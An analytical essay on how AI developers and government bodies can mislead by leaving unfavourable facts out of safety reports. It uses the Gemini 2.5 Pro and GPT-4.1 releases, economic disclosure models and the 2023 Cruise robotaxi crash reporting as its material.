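# Selective omission and credibility in government and developer safety reporting on AI

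## What a safety report promises, and what it means to leave something out

Selective omission in AI safety reporting is the practice of leaving known and mostly unfavourable facts out of a document about the safety of an AI system, while keeping every sentence in it true. Companies that train large AI models, such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, publish safety documents about their own models, and government bodies publish others about the companies' models and promises. Hardly anyone outside a developer can see its test logs, internal incident records or unreleased models, so the published account is often the only evidence a customer, journalist or legislator has. Checking whether each sentence is true will not show them that unfavourable facts were left out.

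In the widest sense, a safety report is any document in which a developer or a government body tells others how safe an AI system is, or whether someone kept a safety commitment. The table lists the main kinds. It includes the safety framework, which is more a rulebook than a report, because developers write most of their other reports with reference to it.

| Document | Who writes it | What it contains | Who reads it, and for what decision |
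|---|---|---|---|
| System card (also called a model card) | The developer, when it releases a model | Test results, known risks, safeguards | Customers and researchers, deciding whether and how to use the model |
| Safety framework | The developer, in advance | The capability levels at which it will add safeguards or hold a model back | Its own managers, for release decisions; outsiders, to hold it to its word |
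| Periodic risk report | The developer, on a schedule | Risks across its models and the state of its safeguards | Boards, regulators and policy staff, judging whether safeguards keep pace |
| Incident report | Usually the developer | An account of one harmful or unintended event | Authorities and affected parties, deciding whether to investigate or warn others |
| Government evaluation | A public testing body, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Commerce Department's CAISI (CAISSI since 2026) | The body's own tests of a model | Ministries and agencies, deciding whether to buy, warn or demand fixes |
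| Government review of commitments | A ministry, regulator or parliamentary body | A finding on whether developers kept their promises | Legislators, deciding whether promises are enough |

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) trace the model card to a framework that Mitchell and colleagues developed at Google in 2019. A recent model card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), has sections on requests for disallowed content, jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's refusals), prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads) and health questions.

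Safety frameworks are newer. Google DeepMind, the Google division that builds the Gemini models, issued its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and had revised it three times by April 2026. The May edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) describes how the framework works. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. One of them is the ability to give a poorly resourced group substantial help towards a mass-casualty attack. Google sets an alert threshold well below each level, and staff compare a model's test scores with this threshold. If the model stays under it, they assume that no model they develop before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. If the model crosses it, the company draws up a response plan, with more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.

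OpenAI's framework has a comparable threshold, called "High", for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In its system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that carries out tasks for the user, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model met this threshold but would take a precautionary approach anyway. Readers can check a decision like that against the framework if the card contains all the results the decision was based on.

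Developers have promised several times to publish such results. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reviews the pledges that Google signed. At the White House in July 2023, Google promised to publish reports on all major releases more powerful than the state of the art at the time, including safety evaluations, significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing. A G7 code of conduct followed in October 2023, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. At Seoul, the companies reserved the right to withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", but agreed to share the withheld detail with their home governments.

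### Correctness and completeness

Someone who publishes a safety report implicitly vouches that its contents are true (correctness) and that it leaves out nothing material within its scope (completeness). Information is material if it is important enough to change a reasonable reader's judgement.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, treats "accurate" and "complete" as separate qualities in *Report Content*, part of its standards for government audits. An accurate report rests on sufficient evidence, and its key facts and figures can be traced to that evidence. A complete report presents the findings "without omission of significant relevant information related to the audit objectives" and makes clear what the auditors did and did not do.

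Accuracy and completeness need different checks. For accuracy, GAO recommends "referencing", in which an experienced auditor who had no part in the work looks in the file for the support behind each statement in the draft. To check completeness, a reviewer has to compare each item in the file with the report and ask why any missing item was left out, which requires access to the whole file.

Completeness also depends on what the report is supposed to cover. If readers might assume that an audit's objectives are broader than they are, GAO wants the auditors to state what was out of scope. If auditors leave out confidential material, they must state its nature. They should also relate the problems they found to the number of cases they examined, since three failures in five runs is a much higher rate than three in five thousand. The firmest rule is that auditors should disclose significant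 facts that are known to them and relevant to their objectives if omitting those facts could mislead knowledgeable users, misrepresent the results or conceal significant improper or illegal practices. These rules don't bind AI companies writing about themselves, but they can be used to assess those companies' reports.

In August 2025, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company's models undergo rigorous safety checks "as part of our development process", including by the UK's AISI, and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google also told TIME that it had given AISI the model only after releasing it to the public. Nothing in the statement to Fortune is plainly false, but a reader who had only that statement would probably have concluded, wrongly, that a government body checked the model before launch.

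### The four conditions

An omission is selective when the author knew the fact, it fell within the report's stated scope, it was material, and the facts the author left out tend to be unfavourable. GAO's rule on silence already covers knowledge, relevance and the power to mislead. This report adds the last condition because every report leaves things out. If the omissions are mostly bad news, the reader will think the system safer than the author knows it to be, whereas omitting good and bad news evenly would make the reader less certain.

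It is hard to establish what an organisation knew. An engineer may have watched a test fail a week before the people drafting the card heard about it. An acknowledged violation, meaning a breach of a rule or commitment that the responsible party or the body writing the report has already admitted elsewhere, is the easy case because neither can claim ignorance of its own admission. If the admission was public, secrecy is also a weak excuse for omitting the violation. GAO suggests that auditors report what is already on the public record even when they fear compromising a legal proceeding.

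Bias in what a developer leaves out is a pattern across omissions, so a single omission cannot show it. Suppose a developer has ten material findings about a model, five reassuring and five worrying, and leaves four of them out of its model card. There are 210 ways to choose four findings from ten, and only five of those include no reassuring findings. If the choice had nothing to do with content, the probability that all four missing findings were worrying would be 5/210, or about 2.4 per cent. If only one finding were missing, the probability that it was worrying would be one half, which is too high to support any conclusion.

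A count like this can show that a report omits bad results more often than good ones, but not why. The company may have wanted to deceive. Its lawyers may have removed anything that could end up in a lawsuit. Or its staff may have rerun tests with bad results more often than those with good ones, as careful people do, and missed the publication date. All of these would leave the same pattern in the published card, and telling them apart takes drafts, emails or testimony. The definition therefore doesn't depend on motive, and the reader is equally misled in each case. But the count requires a list of what the author knew, which outsiders seldom have.

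### What selective omission is not

A single contrary document can expose a false statement. Ignorance is a separate fault from falsehood and omission, because a developer that never ran a test has no result to leave out, though it should tell readers that it did not run it. Google did so in its May 2025 card, writing that its internal tests did not include open-ended expert assessments of chemical risks, but that its outside testers did cover chemistry.

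In the same passage, Google wrote that it tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks both in-house and through outside testers, and that it would "report solely on internal evaluations". This is open redaction, because readers know that the outside testers' findings exist and can ask for them. A redaction stops being open when readers cannot tell that anything is missing.

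When a fact is disclosed late, readers eventually learn it, but anyone who had to decide before then whether to build a product on the model did so without it. Judging the delay requires knowing when the author learned the fact and when readers did, and usually only the second date is public.

General risk language is harder to classify. Chae and colleagues examined the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found that safety sections often rely on disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content" without describing any observed failures. That disclaimer is true of nearly every language model. If a developer has seen its model fail in a particular way, the disclaimer presents the failure as only a possibility, and readers learn nothing about what happened. A general warning should therefore not count as reporting the failure.

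A developer that publishes no safety report may be breaking a promise, but this isn't selective omission. Readers can see that the whole report is missing, and there is no stated scope for a missing fact to fall within. While Gemini 2.5 Pro still had no model card, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, complained that "we have no idea if Google actually did any safety evaluations". But a developer that publishes cards only for models that test well is being selective across releases, and the series will mislead even if each card is complete.

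### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Two releases in the spring of 2025 illustrate these distinctions. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, advertised it as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", and published no model card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", according to Nolan and Kahn. The next day Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not published a card because the release was "experimental", and that it would publish one at the production launch. The label fit the release poorly, because Google had by then opened the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, as TIME later pointed out.

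Google published the first edition of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. The card gave five safety scores, all better than those of an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. It listed two main known safety limitations: the model refused harmless requests and could sound preachy. It included Frontier Safety Framework evaluations among its tests but gave no results for them. Google announced separate reports on dangerous capabilities at the top of the card, "including one coming soon".

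Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that it would publish a fuller report once per model family. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager". He gave two possible explanations for the missing results. Either Google had not finished its safety testing, or it had finished and now held results back until a model reached all users (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

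The detailed results followed on 28 April, according to TIME, and also appear in the edition that Google dated 9 May. The model had reached none of the critical capability levels, but it had reached the alert threshold for one of the cybersecurity levels. Working unaided, it solved 75 of 76 easy hacking challenges, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Google concluded that models might reach the critical level "in the foreseeable future" and wrote that it was putting a response plan in place.

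For twelve days, Google's published card named a preachy tone as a main safety limitation and did not mention the cyber result. That result was material by Google's own standards, since it triggered a response plan. It is less clear what Google knew on 16 April. In the first edition, Google described its tests, including the framework evaluations, as held "prior to release". If that was literally true, its staff had the data for the cyber result three weeks before the card. The May edition removes "prior to release" from that sentence and gives the framework its own section, where Google wrote that tests of the older Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. These changes would fit Bankston's guess that the tests were still unfinished at launch, but they would also fit ordinary editing, and neither edition dates the result.

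The remaining conditions count in Google's favor. It had announced that a report on dangerous capabilities was coming, and it delivered one within two weeks. The results it held back included good news as well as bad, such as the finding that the model had reached no critical level in any of the four risk areas. A company trying to hide only the bad results would have had good reason to publish the good ones. The fairest description is that Google published no report for three weeks, and then for twelve days its disclosure was late but announced.

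Google's handling of government testing looks worse. It had signed a commitment to explain how outside actors such as governments take part in its risk assessments. In April, Fortune asked whether AISI or its US counterpart had received the model, and Google did not answer. The 28 April update mentioned outside testers without naming them. Google disclosed only in August, to TIME, that the testers included the firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that AISI had received the model after its release. Google must have known that date, which was unflattering and mattered to anyone asking whether a government had checked the model before release. This is the closest the affair comes to selective omission, but one item is too few to show a bias, and Google did eventually answer.

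Google answered in August because 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter to the company. In the letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI (2025), they called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked Google to count a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to name the bodies that test each release. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. By then it had also published the promised technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which repeated the finding that the model had reached no critical capability level. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the last update of the Gemini 2.5 Pro card to 27 June 2025. For a later model, Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind issued a separate report on the framework tests.

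### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call a model. It neither published nor promised a system card. OpenAI's reason was that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because the company's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. OpenAI did publish a safety report for those two models, which it released on 16 April.

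The argument has some force if one reads the White House pledge literally, since the pledge covers only releases more powerful than the state of the art. But a model's rank among its developer's products is a poor reason to think it safe. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, and its tests of GPT-4o had found certain risks, which it judged to be below the level that would make the model unsafe to release. Kahn and Nolan observed that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had now passed that level. OpenAI handled a later release better. When it launched o3-pro in June 2025 without a new system card, it explained in its *Model Release Notes* that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3, and it referred readers to the o3 system card, which contains actual test results.

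In April, OpenAI announced that GPT-4.1 would have no safety report, so there was nothing from which to selectively omit results. That changed on 14 May, when the company brought the model to paying ChatGPT users. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.1 "went through standard safety evaluations" and that detailed results were available on a new web page, the Safety Evaluations Hub, which it describes as containing "a subset" of its results. According to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*, the hub covers hallucination (made-up facts), harmful content, obedience to instructions and resistance to jailbreaks. These scores cannot show whether GPT-4.1 had passed a danger threshold for a risk such as biological weapons, which was the open question in April. Engadget also noted that OpenAI both runs the tests and chooses which results to share. Selective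 omission becomes possible once a developer publishes a chosen subset of its results. By using the word "subset", OpenAI fairly warned readers that some results were missing, but did not tell them which.

Later in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* lists GPT-4.1 among the four OpenAI models tested. OpenAI wrote afterwards that Anthropic had identified several areas where OpenAI's models could improve, and that these generally matched the company's own research priorities.

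## What a reader can infer from a report's silence

Readers of OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub have to guess at the results OpenAI left out. They could assume that the missing results resemble the published ones, or that OpenAI left them out because they were worse. Economists have modeled this kind of guess since the early 1980s, mostly for information withheld by salesmen and company managers. In these models, the right guess depends on whether the author had the information and what it would have cost to publish it.

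### The unravelling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may not lie, but he may say nothing or something vague, such as "at least three apples". If he says nothing, buyers can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have earned more by saying so. By the same reasoning, buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague, and he states the true number.

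Economists call this unravelling, because the sellers with the best goods leave the silent group first, followed by the next best. Smith's Stanford lecture, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates this with students who may reveal or hide their grade averages, which are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose that at first only students above 3.8 reveal theirs. The silent students then average 2.9, so any of them above 2.9 would do better by revealing their own average. Once they do, the average among the silent students falls to 2.45, which gives those between 2.45 and 2.9 a reason to reveal theirs too. This continues until silence implies a 2.0.

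In Grossman's general proof, a good seller and a worse one make the same statement. Buyers can't tell the two apart, so they offer a price between what the two products are worth. The better seller would earn more by proving his quality, so he has no reason to keep making that statement. This holds for any two levels of quality, so only the worst seller would say nothing. Buyers can work this out without any experience of the seller. Grossman assumes that they have never dealt with him before and won't again, because a seller in that position has the strongest temptation to mislead.

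Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the same result for a salesman who may withhold any piece of data about a product but may not misstate it. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything withheld is as bad as it could be, so the salesman's best response is to report everything.

The argument depends on four premises: disclosure places no burden on the author, readers can verify what the author discloses, they know the author has the information, and they interpret silence sceptically. If all four held for AI safety reports, selective omission would be pointless, because readers would assume the worst about anything missing.

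Even the claims a report does make can be hard to verify. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. A model's score on a public test is like the diamond's weight, while a statement that a model underwent "rigorous safety checks" is closer to the doctor's claim.

Milgrom's version also requires that the buyer be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", an assumption Milgrom himself calls extreme. A developer with a clean record can write that it had no other incidents, but outsiders would need its internal files to confirm this. Without them, the sentence does little to distinguish that developer from one that had three incidents and wrote the same thing. Grossman suggests a substitute for cases where a seller cannot prove quality. A carmaker may be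 unable to describe its workmanship in a way that buyers can check, but it can offer a warranty against breakdowns. Similarly, an AI developer could promise to pay if someone found an incident that it had left out.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman reports his most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that each missing fact is no better than the worst one reported. Suppose a developer ran ten safety tests, each equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 1, and published the best five scores (0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00), which average 0.90. The missing scores could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.80, so a reader should expect them to average 0.40 and all ten to average 0.65. A reader who took the published scores as typical would overestimate the expected average by 0.25, even though every published score was accurate.

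### When the author may not know

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. The unravelling argument predicts that managers would publish it. In Dye's model, which Smith sets out in his lecture, a manager may have no information to publish and cannot prove this. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one who has no information.

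A simple case shows how much this protects the author. Suppose a system's quality is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the author knows it with probability p. An author who knows the quality can prove it at no cost and wants readers to think as well of the system as possible. He will publish the quality if it is above some threshold t and stay silent if it is below.

Readers who see silence face a mixture of two groups. Uninformed authors make up a share 1 − p of all authors, and their systems have an average quality of 1/2. Informed authors with bad news make up a share pt, and their systems average t/2. The average quality behind silence is therefore

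[(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt].

An author whose quality is exactly t must gain nothing by switching between publishing and silence, so this average has to equal t. Rearranging gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p.

| Probability that the author is informed (p) | Author stays silent below (t) | Share of all authors who stay silent | Share of silent authors who are hiding something |
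|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

The threshold is also the quality readers assume when a report is silent. At p = 0.5, if an author knows his system rates 0.1 and says nothing, readers treat it as a 0.41. At p = 0.9, they treat it as a 0.24. As p approaches 1, the threshold falls towards zero and Grossman's result holds again.

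Poor internal monitoring therefore makes silence easier to excuse. Suppose developers log less of what their models do during internal use, and the chance that a developer notices a problem drops from 0.9 to 0.5. Readers who know about the change will rightly be less suspicious of silence, because most silent developers will have found nothing serious. But the minority who did find something serious and left it out will also draw less suspicion.

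On average, developers neither gain nor lose reputation by monitoring less, since readers who know p rate them accurately as a group, but they do save the cost of monitoring. A developer does gain if it monitors better than readers think. If readers believe that p is 0.5 when it is really 0.9, they rate the systems behind a silent report at 0.41, when those systems average only 0.27. A developer that describes its monitoring in detail gives up part of this advantage, so readers have good reason to ask for the description.

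Unclear test results have a similar effect. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive. He announces good results and keeps quiet about bad ones. Buyers can't tell whether his silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one, so they rate a bad product slightly higher than it deserves.

Kevin Bankston suggested that results were missing from Google's first Gemini 2.5 Pro card because Google either had not finished its tests or was withholding the results. These two explanations match the two kinds of silent author in Dye's model. A reader who applied Grossman's reasoning to the card would have concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached a critical capability level, while one who used Dye's model would have expected moderately bad news, which was closer to the cyber alert that Google later reported.

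### When disclosure is costly

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia dropped a different premise. In his model, readers know that the manager has the information, but publishing it costs something. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015), a set of slides on the model, explains that the manager publishes information above a threshold and withholds information below it.

Suppose quality is again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and publishing costs c. An author at the threshold T does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so T − c must equal T/2, the average quality of everyone below T. The threshold is therefore 2c. If publishing costs 0.1, authors with quality below 0.2 stay silent, and readers assume that silent authors have an average quality of 0.1. If publishing costs 0.5 or more, nobody publishes.

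Smith thinks the cost of disclosure usually explains silence better than Dye's model when managers clearly have the information, as when firms redact contracts that they must file with the US securities regulator. He considers Dye's model more suitable for clinical trials, because investors don't know when the results arrive. Both situations come up in AI safety reporting. If a developer writes that it completed a test before release, readers know it has the result and can ask how publishing it would hurt the developer. They usually don't know whether its staff noticed a model misbehaving during internal use.

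Publishing a safety result takes staff time and may give attackers ideas, expose trade secrets or help someone sue. Most of these problems come from the details, though. A developer can usually say that it found a serious weakness and is withholding the method without helping anyone exploit it. Because that statement takes little effort and carries little risk, readers can apply something close to Grossman's reasoning to its absence. They should allow for the risks of publishing details when a developer says openly that it has withheld something, but they have less reason to excuse a developer that says nothing at all.

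According to Smith, a common criticism of Verrecchia's model is that the cost of disclosure doesn't depend on how good the news is. In safety reporting, it probably does depend on that, because describing a working attack is more dangerous than publishing a clean score and more likely to lead to a lawsuit. A developer that honestly weighs these risks will therefore leave out more bad news than good, and so will one that only wants to look safe.

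These models also predict less candour than companies show. Smith cites an estimate by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that voluntary disclosure models cannot explain how often managers issue unfavourable forecasts. The models assume that managers care only about today's share price, but real managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming or fear a lawsuit for staying quiet. AI developers also publish some bad news, such as Google's cyber result. Their silence is therefore weaker evidence of bad news than the silence of Grossman's apple seller.

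### Whether readers are sceptical enough

Everything so far assumes that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this assumption in a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on the disclosure or the silence. The experimenters also asked senders how they expected receivers to act, and asked receivers what they believed.

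Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and on average their expectations were correct. Receivers' actions and stated beliefs suggested that many were not sceptical enough about withheld information, at least without repeated feedback.

The earlier scale from 0 to 1 shows why feedback matters. Suppose every author knows the quality of their system and can publish it for free, but readers assume that an unreported system rates 0.3. Authors with systems below 0.3 keep quiet, so the average quality of unreported systems is 0.15, half of what readers assume. If readers later learn the true qualities, they will lower their estimate to 0.15. Authors with systems between 0.15 and 0.3 will then start to publish, which lowers the average quality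 of unreported systems to 0.075. Each round of feedback halves the error. If readers never learn the true qualities, they have no reason to correct their estimate, and authors can keep withholding.

Readers of AI safety reports rarely get this feedback, because what a developer leaves out usually stays private. They also have a harder task than the receivers in the game, who at least knew that the sender had something to disclose. Someone reading a system card may not know that a particular test or incident exists, and so may not notice that it is missing. But some of these readers are regulators and journalists who look for gaps as part of their job, and they may well be more suspicious than people playing a game. The experiment shows that people aren't automatically sceptical even in a very simple setting, but we can't assume the effect is the same size for AI reports.

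### What one discovered omission changes

Unlike the buyers in Grossman's model, who meet the seller once, readers of AI safety reports see the same few developers publish repeatedly. They occasionally learn from another source about an incident that a report left out, and they can use this to judge that developer's next report.

Suppose there are two kinds of author. A "complete" author tries to report every incident but accidentally omits 2 per cent. A "selective" author omits 40 per cent. A reader who knows only the author's good reputation assigns a probability of 0.8 that it is complete and 0.2 that it is selective. The reader then learns of an incident from a court filing and doesn't find it in the author's report.

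The probability that the author is complete and omitted the incident is 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016. The probability that the author is selective and omitted it is 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08. Dividing 0.016 by the total of 0.096 gives 0.17, so discovering one omitted incident cuts the reader's confidence that the author is complete from 0.8 to 0.17. The drop is this large because a selective author is 20 times as likely as a complete one to omit the incident, which outweighs the reader's initial 4-to-1 odds that the author was complete.

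Now suppose that the author's next report mentions no incident, and that an incident occurs in 30 per cent of reporting periods. Before the discovery, the reader expected the author to omit 9.6 per cent of incidents. The probability of an omitted incident was therefore 0.3 × 0.096 = 0.029, and the probability of no incident was 0.7. The reader would have put the chance that the author had omitted an incident from this report at 0.029/(0.029 + 0.7), or about 4 per cent. After the discovery, the reader expects the author to omit about 34 per cent of incidents, and the same calculation gives 0.101/0.801, or about 13 per cent.

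The risk has more than tripled, but in seven cases out of eight the silent report still hides no incident. So the reader's opinion of the author has changed much more than the reader's estimate for this one report. A hidden incident would be more likely if incidents were more common. With an incident in 80 per cent of periods, which is plausible for a large developer that runs thousands of AI agents, the same change of opinion would raise the chance of a hidden incident from 28 to 57 per cent.

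Rebuilding confidence takes longer than losing it. Suppose the reader keeps hearing about incidents from other sources and now finds each one in the author's reports. A complete author would include an incident 98 per cent of the time and a selective one 60 per cent of the time, so each incident found raises the odds that the author is complete by a factor of only 1.63. The reader must find six in a row for their confidence to return to 0.79.

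The calculation assumes that the reader found the omitted incident by chance. A critic who checks a hundred incidents and finds one missing from the reports has measured an omission rate of 1 per cent, which fits the complete author much better than the selective author. Anyone who publicises an omission should therefore also say how many incidents they checked.

### Acknowledged violations

A developer might admit in a March blog post that it released a model without the outside tests its own framework required. In September, it publishes a risk report whose section on how well it followed the framework omits the breach. A reader who remembers the blog post already knows about the breach, but learns something from the omission about how the developer decides what to report.

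The omission is informative because the usual excuses for silence don't apply. In Dye's model, a silent author may not know the bad news, but this developer announced it. In Verrecchia's model, the author stays silent to avoid harm from disclosure, but this developer suffered most of that harm in March. That leaves a few innocent explanations and the possibility that the developer omits breaches because they are unflattering.

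The omission is also evidence of how the developer would treat breaches that nobody outside it has heard of. Leaving out a public breach gains the developer little, since attentive readers already know about it, and risks embarrassment, since anyone can compare the report with the blog post. Leaving out a secret breach would gain it more and risk less, so a developer willing to omit the public one would probably omit a secret one too. Readers therefore have reason to put less trust in the developer's silence about everything else. The same reasoning applies to a ministry that reviews developers' promises and omits a breach it has already confirmed in public.

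One could object that a calculating author would report the breach that everyone knows about in order to look honest, and hide only the secret ones. This objection has some merit, so an author earns little credit for reporting an acknowledged violation. Omitting one is strong evidence of selective reporting only if selective authors do so much more often than complete authors. If a complete author left out such a violation 0.2 per cent of the time and a selective one 10 per cent, the omission would lower the reader's confidence that the author is complete from 0.8 to 0.07. If both left it out equally often, the reader's confidence wouldn't change.

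A developer may leave a breach out of its risk report after admitting it in a blog post. The report and the post often have different readers. A legislator who relies on the report may never have seen the post, and the omission misleads that legislator as much as any other would. The developer may also have a standing rule against mentioning breaches in formal documents, which its staff apply without asking what is already public. Such a rule wouldn't require any plan to deceive, but it would also keep secret breaches out of the report.

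### Scope, secrecy and clerical error

An author may reply that the missing item was outside the report's scope. If that's true, the omission isn't selective under the definition used here. A reader can test the claim by checking whether the author kept to the same scope for good news. If a report covers only models released this year but praises a safeguard on an older one, scope doesn't explain why a breach involving that older model is missing. The claim is also more convincing if the author published the scope before the breach than if it first appears in the report.

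Secrecy can be a good reason to omit an incident that isn't public, especially if describing it would reveal a weakness the developer hasn't fixed yet, but it is a poor reason to omit a violation the developer has already acknowledged publicly. The best remaining argument for omitting such a violation is that a formal report may carry more weight in court than a blog post, so lawyers may not want the company to repeat the admission in the report. Even then, the report could refer readers to the earlier statement in a single line.

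Clerical error is harder to rule out, since large organisations do lose track of things. The result in the example above depends heavily on the assumption that a complete author accidentally omits 2 per cent of incidents. If the figure were 10 per cent, one discovered omission would reduce the reader's confidence from 0.8 to 0.5, and a second would reduce it to 0.2. At 2 per cent, two omissions would reduce it to 0.01. A reader who is unsure how often complete authors make mistakes should therefore withhold judgement after the first omission and take the second much more seriously.

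Accidents should also remove good news about as often as bad, so it helps to check whether the other missing items are mostly unfavorable. The author's response is evidence too. An author that promptly corrects the report and explains how the item went missing is acting as a careful author would after a mistake. If the author leaves the report uncorrected after someone points out the gap, clerical error no longer explains why the item is missing.

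## What discovered omissions cost earlier reporters

If the last section's reasoning is right, an author caught leaving something out should lose credibility for more than that one report. Two earlier cases allow a rough test. Cruise, a robotaxi company, left the worst part of a crash out of its reports to regulators in 2023 and lost its California permit within weeks. Critics have accused the US State Department of similar omissions in its yearly reports on arms control, but the department has faced much milder consequences.

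### The Cruise crash

Cruise began running driverless taxis in San Francisco in September 2021. General Motors (GM) had bought the company in 2016 and owned about 79 per cent of it. The fullest account of the crash comes from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM hired to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators. The firm interviewed 88 people and collected more than 205,000 documents. Cruise filed the firm's report with a state regulator (Cruise, 2024).

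On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who had entered a crosswalk against a red light, and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

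Cruise employees were exchanging messages about the dragging by 3:45 the next morning. At 6:28 staff received a link to a 45-second video from nine of the car's cameras that showed the dragging. It was also discussed at leadership meetings at 6:00 and 6:45, which 109 people attended in total. All of this happened before Cruise's first meeting with officials, at 10:05 in the mayor's office. The dragging was described as "the biggest issue" in notes from a preparatory meeting that morning.

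Cruise's staff nevertheless planned to play the video, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions. Their talking points for the two state regulators didn't mention the dragging.

| Audience | What Cruise told or showed them on 3 October | When Cruise gave them the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator | A video that a Cruise engineer paused at the moment of impact and never resumed | 1:40 p.m. the same day, when Cruise sent the full video |
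| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Probably the full video, but with connection problems; the DMV's officials say the footage ended when the car first stopped | 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses taxi services | An account by telephone that left out the dragging; Cruise's employee says he offered to show the video, and the CPUC's analyst says he didn't | 19 October |
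| San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department | The full video, played several times | During the meeting |
| Journalists | A 21-second clip that ended just before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian | 24 October, in a blog post |

The city officials asked about the car's second movement as soon as they watched the video. A Cruise employee who was also seeing it for the first time compared the moment to a "jolt of lightning". So people who saw the whole video learned about the movement, but the other officials didn't know it had happened and had no reason to ask. According to one interviewee, a Cruise participant remarked after the DMV meeting that "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask".

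NHTSA's staff found the dragging by watching the video Cruise had sent them. The DMV learned about it from another government agency. On 16 October, DMV officials told Cruise that they had been misled.

### The written reports

Cruise also had to describe the crash to NHTSA in writing, within one day and again after ten days. On its form, NHTSA asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging drafted the one-day report. Reviewers changed "launching" to "deflecting" in the sentence about how the Nissan had thrown the pedestrian, but nobody discussed whether to mention the dragging. The deputy general counsel, who had to approve the report, had talked about the dragging that morning while preparing for the NHTSA meeting.

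For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident, particularly the pedestrian. One colleague, referring only to her medical condition, replied that there was none. The paralegal then reported "no updates". That was arguably true, because Cruise had known about the dragging before it filed the first report. Cruise did not report until 3 November, after GM had pressed for a fuller account, that the car had tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward".

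A Cruise lawyer had meanwhile drafted an internal defence. He argued that the reports existed only to notify NHTSA that a crash had occurred, and that NHTSA already had the video. The first argument fails because the form explicitly asks for post-crash details. The second is better, since NHTSA received the video about an hour before the one-day report. But anyone who had only the report would have had no reason to think that the car had moved again.

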